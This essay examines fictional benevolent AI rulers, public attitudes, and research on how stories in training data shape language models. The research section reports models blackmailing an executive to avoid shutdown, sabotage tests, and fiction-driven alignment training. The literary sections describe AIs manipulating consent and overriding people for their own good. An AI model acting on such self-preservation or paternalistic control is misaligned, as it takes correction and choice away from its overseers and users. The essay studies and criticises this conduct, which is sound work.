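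Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this loss. He imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything at least as well as people can. People who lost paid work could still spend their time on exercise, study or their children. The deeper problem is that a drug might replace the exercise and a machine might be the better parent. Bostrom is still fairly hopeful. Pleasure doesn't need a purpose, and people can set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Some goals also depend on a particular person, as when a friend wants a song from you and not a better one from a machine.

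This problem doesn't depend on who governs, since a perfectly obedient genie would leave people with just as little to do. A wise ruler might reduce it by refusing to help, which Yudkowsky wishes the Minds would do more often. But people would then struggle only because the ruler allowed it, like children whose parents let them win at cards, and they would probably know it.

### Satisfied through friendship and ponies

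In the novella *Friendship is Optimal*, by a writer who uses the name Iceman, a toy company commissions an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs the games studio, builds an AI version of the cartoon's Princess Celestia. According to TV Tropes, the AI's only drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and it promises that this will be "completely consensual". It invites people to upload their minds into the game and live there as ponies.

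The promise of consent is weaker than it sounds. TV Tropes notes that the AI understands people well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. It can also keep asking, and nobody who has uploaded can easily go back. Suppose someone has a 98% chance of refusing in any given week. The chance of holding out for five years is

0.98^260 ≈ 0.5%.

Some readers apparently needed to be told that the story was meant as horror, which is understandable because the ponies are happy. They are safe and have friends, and the AI, Celestia, fits each life to the person living it. The restriction to ponies is absurd, but it exists only because of the toy company's contract. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a blog post, objects that no existing AI resembles Celestia, because developers don't give their systems a single goal to maximise. That is a fair point about how developers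 build AI, but a company that trains a popular assistant still influences the form in which people get what they ask for.

Even if Hanna had left out the ponies, the AI would still decide what situations people faced, and so influence what they came to want. A defender could reply that parents, schools and advertisers already shape people's wishes, and that a kind machine might do it more responsibly. But these existing influences compete, so a child can learn from a friend or a book that her parents are wrong. A ruler that controlled every influence could remove the disagreement that lets people reconsider what they want.

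In Yudkowsky's story "Failed Utopia #4-2", a programmer who wants people to be happy builds an AI that isn't allowed to alter their minds. Its 107 precautions include never wanting to lie or to tamper with anyone's personality. A married man named Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars with a younger body, beside an astonishingly beautiful woman who was created five minutes earlier. The AI has separated men and women because it has decided that they can't make each other as happy as partners made for the purpose, and it expects humans to be considerably happier, starting in about a week.

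Stephen objects, and the AI agrees that people would never have programmed it this way if they had known the consequences, but it wasn't programmed to care. This is a failure of alignment, but the prediction about next week raises a harder problem. If Stephen comes to love his new life, his later approval might seem to justify what the AI did, even though the AI created the conditions for that approval. Asking only what he wanted beforehand isn't enough, because people sometimes learn that their old wishes were mistaken. A ruler has to decide whether to follow his earlier or later views, and it can influence the later ones.

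The story also includes a democratic check. The AI will die once 90% of humanity has asked for its death, and when it talks to Stephen the figure is already about 89.8%. It soon disappears, but its changes to the world remain. The vote the programmer gave people worked, but they could use it only after the AI, which matured in about three hours, had finished its work.

### What is the right to leave worth?

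The Thunderhead lets people move to regions with different laws, and the Culture lets whole habitats break away. A right to leave partly answers every complaint so far. People who stay can partly claim to have chosen their ruler, and those who want a harder life can look for one.

How much it answers depends on where they can go. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government simply by staying. He compared it to telling a man whom others had carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority, since he is free to jump into the sea. Roughly,

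worst life people will accept inside = value of life outside − cost of leaving.

Suppose life under the machine is worth 100, life outside is worth 60, and the difficulty of leaving subtracts 10. The machine could let life inside decline to 50 before anyone left. If it also let life outside decline to 20, people would stay until life inside was worth only 10. In *Friendship is Optimal*, civilisation collapses around those who refuse to become ponies, so life outside gets worse the longer they wait.

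The Culture usually tries to improve other societies, but this can leave its dissenters with fewer alternatives. In Banks's *Matter* (2008), its agents become involved with a warrior society, and by the end a former servant has become a political leader there with the Culture's backing. The new government will probably be better than the old one, but someone who had moved there to escape the Minds' influence would encounter it there too.

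A responsible ruler couldn't completely ignore people who left, because they might build a dangerous weapon or keep their children as slaves. If the machine polices them to prevent this, they remain under its power even though they no longer use its services, and by Pettit's definition it still dominates them. Leaving would therefore help someone who felt smothered or useless much more than someone who objected to having a master.

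Letting dissenters leave could also make life worse for those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that when the most dissatisfied people leave an organisation, it can lose the critics who would have pushed it to improve. A ruler that let every dissenter go might hear no complaints and conclude that it was governing well.

### Would a perfectly aligned ruler step down?

These objections may still apply to a perfectly aligned machine, depending partly on what it is aligned with. If it cares only about people's welfare, it could keep them healthy and content for ever without giving them any control over the machine. If it cares about everything they value, including running their own affairs, it would count its own rule as a harm and might give up power, as Asimov's Machines eventually did.

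Even handing government back to people wouldn't fully satisfy Pettit, because a superintelligence could take it away again whenever it liked. To lose that ability, it would have to destroy or cripple itself, which might leave people defenceless against a worse machine. Alignment therefore does less to remove the objection about domination than any other objection, though someone who cares only about actual interference would have nothing left to object to.

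The worry that a machine ruler would manufacture people's wishes is mostly a doubt about whether it is aligned. A machine that properly respected people wouldn't wear them down until they agreed, or break up their marriages. But it would still have to choose between what they want now and what they would want later, and good intentions don't settle that choice. Alignment would also solve only part of the problem of legitimacy, because it would make the machine's explanations honest but wouldn't give anyone a way to check them.

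People also disagree about whether they want a ruler. Sparrow doesn't want a master, however kind, while Wozniak would apparently enjoy being looked after. A machine could offer its services to Wozniak and leave Sparrow alone, but it would have the same power over both.

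## Do these stories change what people and AI models expect?

Most people with a view on whether they want a machine ruler have encountered one in films or novels, but those stories may have matched what they already thought without changing it. It takes an experiment to show that a story changes people's minds, and different evidence to show that it changes what governments or engineers do.

Language models also learn from stories, because their training text includes a lot of science fiction. Researchers can train a model again from scratch on different text, which they could never do with a person's upbringing.

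### Eight hopes and fears

In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming useless. They hope for machines that satisfy every wish but fear that people will stop needing one another. They hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will turn on them.

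Most of the fictional rulers fit this scheme. The humanoids free Underhill from work until he sits with his hands folded, and Colossus starts out as a weapon against the Soviet Union. The Minds fit it less well, because people in the Culture have lost control of their civilisation and mostly don't object.

Cave and Dihal, with Kate Coughlan, also surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about the eight ideas. Only the promises of an easier life and a longer life aroused more excitement than concern. The public's worries therefore resemble the novelists', but the survey can't show which came first. The resemblance also came partly from the survey's design, because Cave and Dihal had taken the eight ideas from existing works.

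Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on what the public thinks of AI, and they mentioned *The Terminator* most often. This is informed opinion, but the interviews did not measure the public's views directly.

Surveys do find that people who watch a lot of science fiction differ from others in their attitudes to AI and robots. This could happen even if no film ever changed anyone's mind. Take 1,000 people, half of them already worried about intelligent machines, and suppose that 60% of the worried and 40% of the rest go to see a film about a robot uprising. The share of worried people is then

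300 ÷ 500 = 60% among those who saw it, and 200 ÷ 500 = 40% among those who didn't.

The 20-point gap comes entirely from who bought a ticket. Memory is another difficulty. *Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, asked participants which of 16 robot films and series they had seen and how well they remembered them. Someone who finds robots frightening may simply remember more of what they watched.

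### A short story and a strange robot

Experimenters can get around this by deciding who reads what. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, had 75 people interact with Telenoid, a humanlike robot that many find unsettling. Beforehand, some read a short story about it, some read a leaflet of facts, and some read nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than either of the other groups. The comparison with the leaflet group suggests that the story had an effect that information alone didn't.

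The experiment was small, though. If the three groups were equal, each had 25 people. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), comparing two such groups will reliably detect only a difference of about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations,

which is large for psychology. Small experiments that do find something also tend to exaggerate it. And finding a robot less creepy on first meeting is a long way from agreeing to let it govern.

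No experiment seems to have tested stories of benevolent rule in particular, and it isn't obvious what one would find. One reader of *Thunderhead* might get used to the idea of an AI government, as Mara and Appel's readers got used to Telenoid, while another might notice for the first time what such a government would take away.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes studying reactions to technologies that don't exist yet by putting volunteers into controlled simulations of possible futures and recording what they do. Researchers could give half the volunteers a novel about a kind machine ruler, then have everyone play a week-long shared game in which an AI administrator sets the rules and sometimes overrules the players. This would measure behaviour instead of opinions. But the volunteers, like the players who merged with Helios, could leave when the game ended, so they might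 not act as they would under a ruler they couldn't escape.

### Seats in parliament for an AI

Researchers have asked about AI government more directly in opinion surveys. In 2019, researchers at IE University in Spain asked Europeans whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and about 25% did. In 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI that had access to the respondents' data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour.

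Europeans' enthusiasm for machine rule probably didn't double in two years, since the two surveys used different questions and covered different countries. The second also proposed having fewer politicians, which many people would like regardless of what replaced them. A survey could separate support for AI from the wish for fewer politicians by offering some respondents an AI and others a panel of retired judges or citizens chosen by lot. Neither question distinguished an AI that decides from one that only advises. People might want an AI that advises but end up with one that decides, like the world that came to depend on Asimov's Machines. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, when few respondents had had a useful conversation with a computer, so today's answers could be quite different.

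The 2021 results give a reason to doubt that fiction explains them. In Spain 66% supported the idea, while in Britain 69% opposed it, although both countries have had the same Terminator films for forty years. Differences in national literature might explain a little of the gap, but trust in politicians and experience of government seem much more likely explanations. Neither survey established what respondents had read or watched.

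### The Terminator in the conference room

The best-studied case of fiction's possible influence on policy is the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who is struck by how much the Terminator films influence the debate and wonders whether people would fear such weapons if the films didn't exist. His question can't be tested, because nobody can observe how the debate would have gone without the films.

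In a post on Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported that people supported a campaign to ban autonomous weapons just as much when the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as when it used the drier phrase "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that the robots themselves frighten people, whatever they are called. Another possible explanation is that the drier phrase also makes people think of the Terminator. Carpenter thought the label did affect media coverage, so fiction might influence governments through journalists without changing voters' minds.

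Good Authority describes a survey experiment on the same dispute. The amount of science fiction people watched predicted their attitudes to robots, but this finding has the same ticket-buying problem. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* argues that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely check it against observation. To check it, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events. Even this kind of evidence is missing for machine government. Some technology leaders say that novels inspired them, but that is their own account of their motives.

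### How a story gets into a model

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. That text includes stories, plot summaries, reviews, fan encyclopaedias and arguments about whether Colossus was right. To predict what HAL 9000 will say when an astronaut asks to come back inside, a model has to learn something about how fictional AIs behave.

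Developers then train the model to answer users as an AI assistant. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, describe the result as role play. The software lays out the conversation like a script with labelled speakers, and the model writes one character's lines. *Open Character Training* (2025) calls this character "under-specified", because developers can't say in advance how it should behave in every situation. What people have already written about AIs is an obvious source for filling the gaps.

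Shanahan and Singler examined two long conversations between Shanahan and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and traced the model's imagery to scripture, science fiction, obscure intellectual movements and online communities. In one conversation, after much coaxing, the model played a godlike intelligence that had come to guide humanity, a role close to that of a benevolent machine ruler. It borrowed from Buddhist prophecies of a future Buddha. Shanahan had steered the conversation towards such themes, so it shows only that the model could play this role.

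Anthropic has some evidence that models fall into such roles without being asked. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) revisited the company's blackmail experiments, in which models threatened an executive to avoid being shut down. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its safety training was partly tied to the name.

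### Changing the library

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small, 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different texts. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, from safety research to characters like HAL. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before they were trained as assistants.

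| Training text | Dilemmas the added documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The 51% figure is especially weak evidence of corruption, because a model choosing at random would score 50%. After the researchers trained the models as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also chose badly less often than the ordinary one, possibly because later training can correct a fault more easily once the model has learned a clear concept of it.

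These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the helpful documents described situations much like those in the test. Tice and colleagues also tried thousands of stories with kindly AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but got much weaker results than with the other documents. The researchers suggest this is because most of a story's words describe scenery and plot.

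Anthropic had more success with stories. Kutasov and colleagues generated fiction about AIs that follow the company's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. Together, the stories and other documents about the constitution reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, depending on the test. The researchers value fiction because a narrator can give the character's reasons. In a separate experiment, training a model on examples of AIs refusing to misbehave reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, or to 3% when the examples also explained the refusal.

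Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the blackmail came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments support this claim less well than they support using good stories as a remedy, because good stories could improve a model whatever had made it misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues also admit that they don't know which features of the stories matter, and they tested their own company's models with their own tests.

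The effect may not last either. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models read many documents about dispatchers who choose ships by a fair-minded charter, then trained them on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two conflicted, the main model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

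### What SciFi-Benchmark measured

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used science fiction to test AI models. They had a language model list 824 works, find the moments when a machine made an important decision, and write alternatives to what it did, which produced 9,056 questions. The machines' decisions in the original works matched what people thought they should do only 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini agreed with people 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% of the time when it was given a written constitution generated from the stories.

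The headline figures rest on 51 questions that people had labelled. If each supplied one decision by a fictional machine, the margin of error on the 21.2% is about

1.96 × √(0.212 × 0.788 ÷ 51) ≈ 11 percentage points

either way. The gap is much too big for chance to explain, but it doesn't mean much. Authors choose machines that go wrong for the sake of the plot. A machine in a novel also commits the act, while Gemini only has to recognise the right answer, and the blackmail experiments showed how little that can guarantee.

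The language model worked from memory, without the books or scripts, and made mistakes. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to itself. In the benchmark, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, which makes it similar to VIKI. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a question can be useful without matching the film. This is reasonable for a test of ethics, but it means that the 21.2% is partly based on plots that differ from the original stories.

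The benchmark is also poorly suited to benevolent rulers because it counts an answer only where the human judges agreed. A case like the demotion of Vrasayana, which Byerley found horrible and Calvin found wonderful, would probably be excluded. The result most relevant to role play came from giving Gemini instructions designed to make it misbehave. Its agreement with people fell to 23.3%, about the same as the fictional machines', and the constitution raised it back to 92.3%.

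### Would a kind ruler teach a model to rule?

A model trained on stories about the Minds or the Thunderhead might learn to run everything as well as to be kind, because these characters do both. If good characters improve models, a developer might be tempted to use these ones because they are the best loved.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some evidence that AI models can pick up behavior and preferences from characters in stories. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser reacted to an insult by slipping harmful suggestions into otherwise friendly advice. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. In another experiment, the advisers gave good advice and never said they disliked working on spreadsheets, but their body language hinted at it. After training on these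 stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories.

When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. This suggests that a kind ruler could be a riskier example for an assistant than a cruel one. Colossus is nothing like a helpful assistant, so an assistant might copy little from it. The Thunderhead is patient, affectionate and always available, which is roughly what developers want, but it also arranges a kidnapping for Greyson's own good without asking him. Cruel characters would not be harmless either, because the model also learned the dismissive character's habit and showed it when someone told it to be dismissive.

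This is an extrapolation, because every character in those experiments was human and most of the habits were trivial, such as suddenly talking about bees. The stories repeated the same habit hundreds or thousands of times, whereas Banks's novels are a tiny fraction of a model's training data. Governing also involves a long series of decisions rather than a single habit, and a model could express admiration for the Thunderhead's confidence without ever applying it to a request to fix somebody's calendar.

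Later training might remove a model's inclination to rule, since 164 examples were enough to overturn the charter. But it could remove the model's kindness just as easily, and if the model still talked like the Thunderhead, it would be hard to tell which of the two it had lost.

Developers who have published their methods have chosen a different sort of character. Some of Anthropic's training examples came from a model instructed to object loudly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. In one response reproduced by Kutasov and colleagues, the trained model accepts that the company's leaders are entitled to wipe it, even though this defeats its goal. It behaves more like a conscientious civil servant than a Mind. Tice and colleagues likewise count grabbing resources or avoiding shutdown as the wrong answer, so a model that reasoned like VIKI would fail their test no matter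 how much it cared about humanity.

A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write two sets of stories about equally kind AIs, one in which the AI acts for people's good without asking and one in which it asks first and accepts a refusal. They could then train a copy of the same model on each set and test how often each copy takes decisions away from users. If the first copy did so more often, portraying the AI as kind would not have been enough to keep the model from learning to rule.

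## How do technology leaders and AI safety writers use these stories?

Several heads of AI companies have publicly praised Iain Banks's Culture novels. People can cite a novel as a goal, a forecast, a warning, or just decoration, such as a source for a ship's name, although critics often assume that these leaders are trying to build what they read about. Unlike someone who just names a ship after a novel, someone who cites it as a goal or a forecast should explain how its machines became kind.

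### Elon Musk's ships and politics

SpaceX lands its rockets on uncrewed ships at sea. Elon Musk named three of them *Just Read the Instructions*, *Of Course I Still Love You* and *A Shortfall of Gravitas*, according to the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias. The first two are the names of starships mentioned in *The Player of Games*, and the third shortens a ship's name from *Look to Windward*.

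Musk also named the office that manages his personal wealth Excession. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) take this to mean that he sees himself as a superior intellect, beyond current moralities, who manipulates machines and politicians, which is a lot to infer from a name. They also mistakenly describe the landing ships as rockets and trace the ships' names to the wrong novel. The names show little more than that Musk likes the books.

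In June 2018, Elon Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" (Carroll, *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*). This presents the Culture, Banks's fictional society, as a goal. Gillis (2018), in *Is Elon Musk an Anarchist?*, thought Musk was trolling and pointed out that he was in a labour dispute at the time. Musk had also written that socialism versus capitalism was "not even the right question".

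In December 2019 he advised a reader to try *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*. Banks shows no admiration for billionaires in *Surface Detail*. Its villain is the richest man in his civilisation, who keeps a woman as his property and murders her in the opening chapter.

### A forecast with machines in charge

Musk made his fullest statement in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026). He predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he said it was unlikely, since chimpanzees aren't in charge of humans. He later suggested science fiction for people who want a sense of what is coming, and called the Culture books the "best envisioning of an AI future" he had read.

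Musk is using the novels here as a forecast. In *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson goes further, writing that Musk acknowledged his ideas about AI came "straight from the novelist". The transcript doesn't support this. Musk says Banks gives the best description of the future he expects, but he could expect that future for other reasons. In the same interview, he says he wants the future of *Star Trek* or *Star Wars*, and that *Star Wars*, the first film he saw in a cinema, may have had a profound effect on him. Language Log's *The future of AI* (2024) claims that Banks's vision has motivated Musk since he was a student, but offers no evidence.

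As evidence about the future, a novel deserves as much weight as its author's own forecasts, and Banks made few about AI. He told Roberts that he wasn't terribly interested in the scientific debates. He strongly suspected that AI was inevitable, barring catastrophes, but he thought it was too early to argue about what it would be like, which is the question Musk relies on him to answer.

Minton Beddoes told Musk that she didn't find the Culture very appealing because its humans lack agency. "They have agency," he replied, then added, "In their small way." When she said that Banks was a socialist with a very different political philosophy, Musk wasn't sure he entirely agreed. He may have meant that Banks's philosophy was closer to his own than she thought. If he meant that Banks wasn't a socialist, he was wrong, since Ferguson notes that Banks declared his support for the Scottish Socialist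 Party in 2002.

### Hassabis, Amodei, Bezos and Zuckerberg

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, treats the Culture mainly as a goal. Boucher and McAvan collect his statements about it. He called the series "brilliant" on Twitter in April 2018, and on a DeepMind podcast in 2020 he said it portrays the universe after humanity has built AI "and co-exists with it". In a 2023 interview with Ezra Klein, he called it the best picture of a future with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. "Co-exists" understates the imbalance in the Culture, where machines do all the important work and humans are, by Banks's own account, partly pets.

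Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a more detailed argument in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay about how AI could improve the world. He says early on that he wants to avoid a science-fiction tone, but near the end he discusses *The Player of Games*, in which Gurgeh beats the Emperor of Azad at the game that decides who rules. He says the victory illustrates that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a contest designed by a ruthless society. He thinks such values win because most people find fairness and cooperation hard to argue with, so small decent choices add up over time.

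The novel can illustrate this argument but can't support it, because Banks decided who would win. He also made the contest easy to judge by pitting the Culture against an empire that broadcasts torture for entertainment, so readers learn little from it about whether decency beats cruelty. Ferguson complains that the contrast between the Culture and its sadistic enemies is cartoonish.

Even within the story, the Culture doesn't rely on its values alone. Special Circumstances blackmails Gurgeh into playing, and when the losing Emperor tries to shoot him, a drone's protective field reflects the shot and kills the Emperor. Such technology makes it easier for the Culture to be decent. Amodei recognizes that power matters, since in the same essay he urges democracies to keep a lead in AI and use its benefits to win other countries over, which is roughly what Contact does for the Culture. But he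 borrows the Culture's values without its government and says almost nothing about the Minds that run it, whereas Musk seems content with their rule.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, have said much less. Bezos called the series "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon announced a television adaptation in 2018, which fell through two years later. The article in Diário de Notícias says Banks's Orbitals influenced Bezos's plans for people to live in space, but it gives no source. When Bezos presented those plans in 2019, he credited the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed rotating space colonies in the 1970s. Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Both men were recommending books they enjoyed, which doesn't commit them to supporting machine government.

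### Who owns the robots?

These readers take the abundance and the kind machines from Banks, but mostly leave out his economics. The Culture has no money, private property or companies. Banks described it to Roberts as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and said he pretty much despised American libertarianism. A critic of Musk and Bezos quotes that remark but leaves out what Banks said next, that libertarianism could be a progressive force in the right circumstances and that he would probably agree with it in significant areas. The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* is a reply to the critic's article.

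Banks's history of the Culture is harder to reconcile with a space company, because the Culture's founders broke away from states and corporations. In his essay on the Culture, Banks argued that people in a space habitat depend on one another so completely that they would have to be socialists inside it, however loosely the habitats dealt with each other. A company town on Mars would be more like the corporations the founders left than the society they built.

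Leaving out the economics matters because of how Musk expects people to live without jobs. He told The Economist that money won't matter by 2036 and that until then the US Treasury should simply send people cheques. This wouldn't cause inflation, he said, as long as robots increased the supply of goods faster than the government increased the supply of money. Roughly,

price level = money supply × how often each dollar changes hands ÷ output.

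If output grew by 1,000%, or elevenfold, the money supply grew fivefold and the speed of spending stayed the same, prices would fall to

5 ÷ 11 ≈ 45%

of their old level. The arithmetic is fine, but an average price doesn't determine who can pay it. Someone with no job and no cheque can't buy bread at 45% of the old price. In Banks's novels nobody needs a cheque, because nobody owns the factories. In Musk's version everyone would depend on owners who agree to be taxed, or on a government that keeps printing money for people whose work it no longer needs.

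Musk says he expects to pay many trillions of dollars in tax and is fine with that. Others may be less willing. The economist Ioana Marinescu, quoted in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’* (Rogelberg, 2026), worries that those who benefit from AI will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

Some goods would also stay scarce. In a post that Diário de Notícias translated, Musk says that AI and robots will let everyone have a penthouse, and tells people to read the Culture books to see what this future will be like. Robots could build many towers, but most homes in a forty-storey tower would still be below the top floor.

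### Taking the vision without the politics

A reader doesn't have to accept everything in a novel to learn from it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don’t Understand Him* (2025), by someone who has led discussions of *The Player of Games* at least ten times, criticizes Musk harshly but grants that readers often miss or set aside a book's politics, as many people do when they love Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* but dislike his views.

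The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, defends Musk and Bezos more boldly, arguing that they understand Banks better than their critics do. Karl Marx expected capitalism to become more and more productive until scarcity ended. If he was right, entrepreneurs are bringing the Culture closer, whatever they think of socialism. This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, because someone can consistently run a company and hope for a world without companies. But it doesn't explain why owners would give up their property once machines could provide for everyone, and in Banks's account the Culture's founders had to rebel.

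Some parts of a fictional vision are safer to drop than others, depending on what they do. A future without the Culture's drug glands could be just as prosperous, but in the novels, common ownership ensures that the machines' output reaches everyone. Musk's cheques are at least an attempt to replace common ownership. Hassabis and Amodei both hope that AI's benefits will be widely shared, but praising the Culture doesn't explain how to share them.

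Boucher and McAvan see a more serious danger, which is that the novels seem to excuse harm on the way to utopia. They think this is part of the novels' appeal to powerful people, because Special Circumstances does bad things for good ends. None of the statements quoted above mentions Special Circumstances, so this is mostly their interpretation. They are more convincing when they make the more modest point that a story in which machines govern well lets people discuss the future without asking who chose the machines or who could remove them. When Minton Beddoes raised the loss of agency, Musk defended the Culture only by saying that its people have some agency.

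Ferguson rejects the Culture as a forecast for another reason. He thinks it very unlikely that AI will produce limitless abundance, or that its priorities will match those of humans and many other species, as the Culture assumes. Someone with only Ferguson's objection would welcome the Culture if those assumptions proved true, whereas Yudkowsky objects to living under the Minds even if everything works.

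### Tegmark's twelve futures

Max Tegmark, who wrote the story of the Omega Team, offers readers a choice of destinations instead of a single one. A later chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve futures:

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | Everyone knows that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
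| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without private property, on a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone building another |
| Protector god | An AI secretly improves people's lives while letting them feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions, well or badly |
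| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who come to see them as worthy children |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like animals in a zoo |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently bans some AI research |
| Reversion | People return to a simpler society without advanced technology |
| Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself before building a superintelligence |

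Two of these closely resemble fictional rulers. The benevolent dictator divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life and lets people move between them, much as the Thunderhead does with its charter regions. The protector god hides, as Asimov's Machines hide their purposes. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering continue, because people would notice if earthquakes never hit towns. The designers of such a machine would have to defend deliberately allowing suffering, much as believers have long had to explain why a good God allows it.

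The Culture doesn't fit any single row of the table. Machines hold the power, as under the benevolent dictator, but nobody owns property, as in the egalitarian utopia, which has no superintelligence. Who rules and who owns things are therefore separate questions, and someone who names the Culture as a goal has answered both. In Musk's forecast, machines rule, as they do in Banks's novels, but shareholders keep their ownership for at least the next few years.

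Tegmark attaches no probabilities to his twelve futures, so they are no better than novels as forecasts. They are more useful for choosing a goal, because a reader who compares them has to explain what is wrong with the eleven they reject. The list can still mislead by leaving out mixed outcomes. All the peaceful futures with a superintelligence in Tegmark's table are fairly simple, but a real one might combine a kind machine in one country with a conqueror in the next.

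### Russell's warnings

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, mostly uses stories as warnings. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he uses the legend of King Midas to show what happens when people give a powerful machine a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food turned to gold too. Russell dismisses the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and starts to hate people, because a machine only has to be competent to be dangerous.

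He also cites Forster's "The Machine Stops" when he discusses how people could become helpless. Each generation has to learn what the last one knew. About a hundred billion people have ever lived, and if each spent ten years learning, the total is

100,000,000,000 × 10 = 1 trillion years

of effort to keep civilisation's knowledge alive in human heads. If machines could do everything that this knowledge is for, people would have much less reason to make the effort, and one generation that stopped might be enough to break the chain.

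Russell's arguments don't depend on the stories. Someone who had never heard of Midas could still see that a machine will sacrifice whatever its objective omits. Without the passage about Gurgeh, Amodei's claim that people find fairness hard to argue with would depend on historical evidence. Musk's prediction of abundance depends on what robots can do, so it doesn't need Banks's novels either. But without the novels, he has less support for his confidence that people will enjoy living under machines. He could still argue that a curious AI would keep us around, but that is compatible with several of Tegmark's futures, including the zoo.

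### Did a novel change any decision?

The best candidate for a project inspired by these stories is Neuralink, the company Musk co-founded in 2016 to connect brains to computers. In Banks's Culture novels, people can have a "neural lace", a mesh that grows inside the skull and links the brain to machines. Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that when he first read Banks, he thought such a device might protect people from AI. He took a specific idea from a particular author and acted on it, though this is his own account, given years later. The novels also offer little reason to expect the plan to work, since people with a neural lace come nowhere near matching the Minds.

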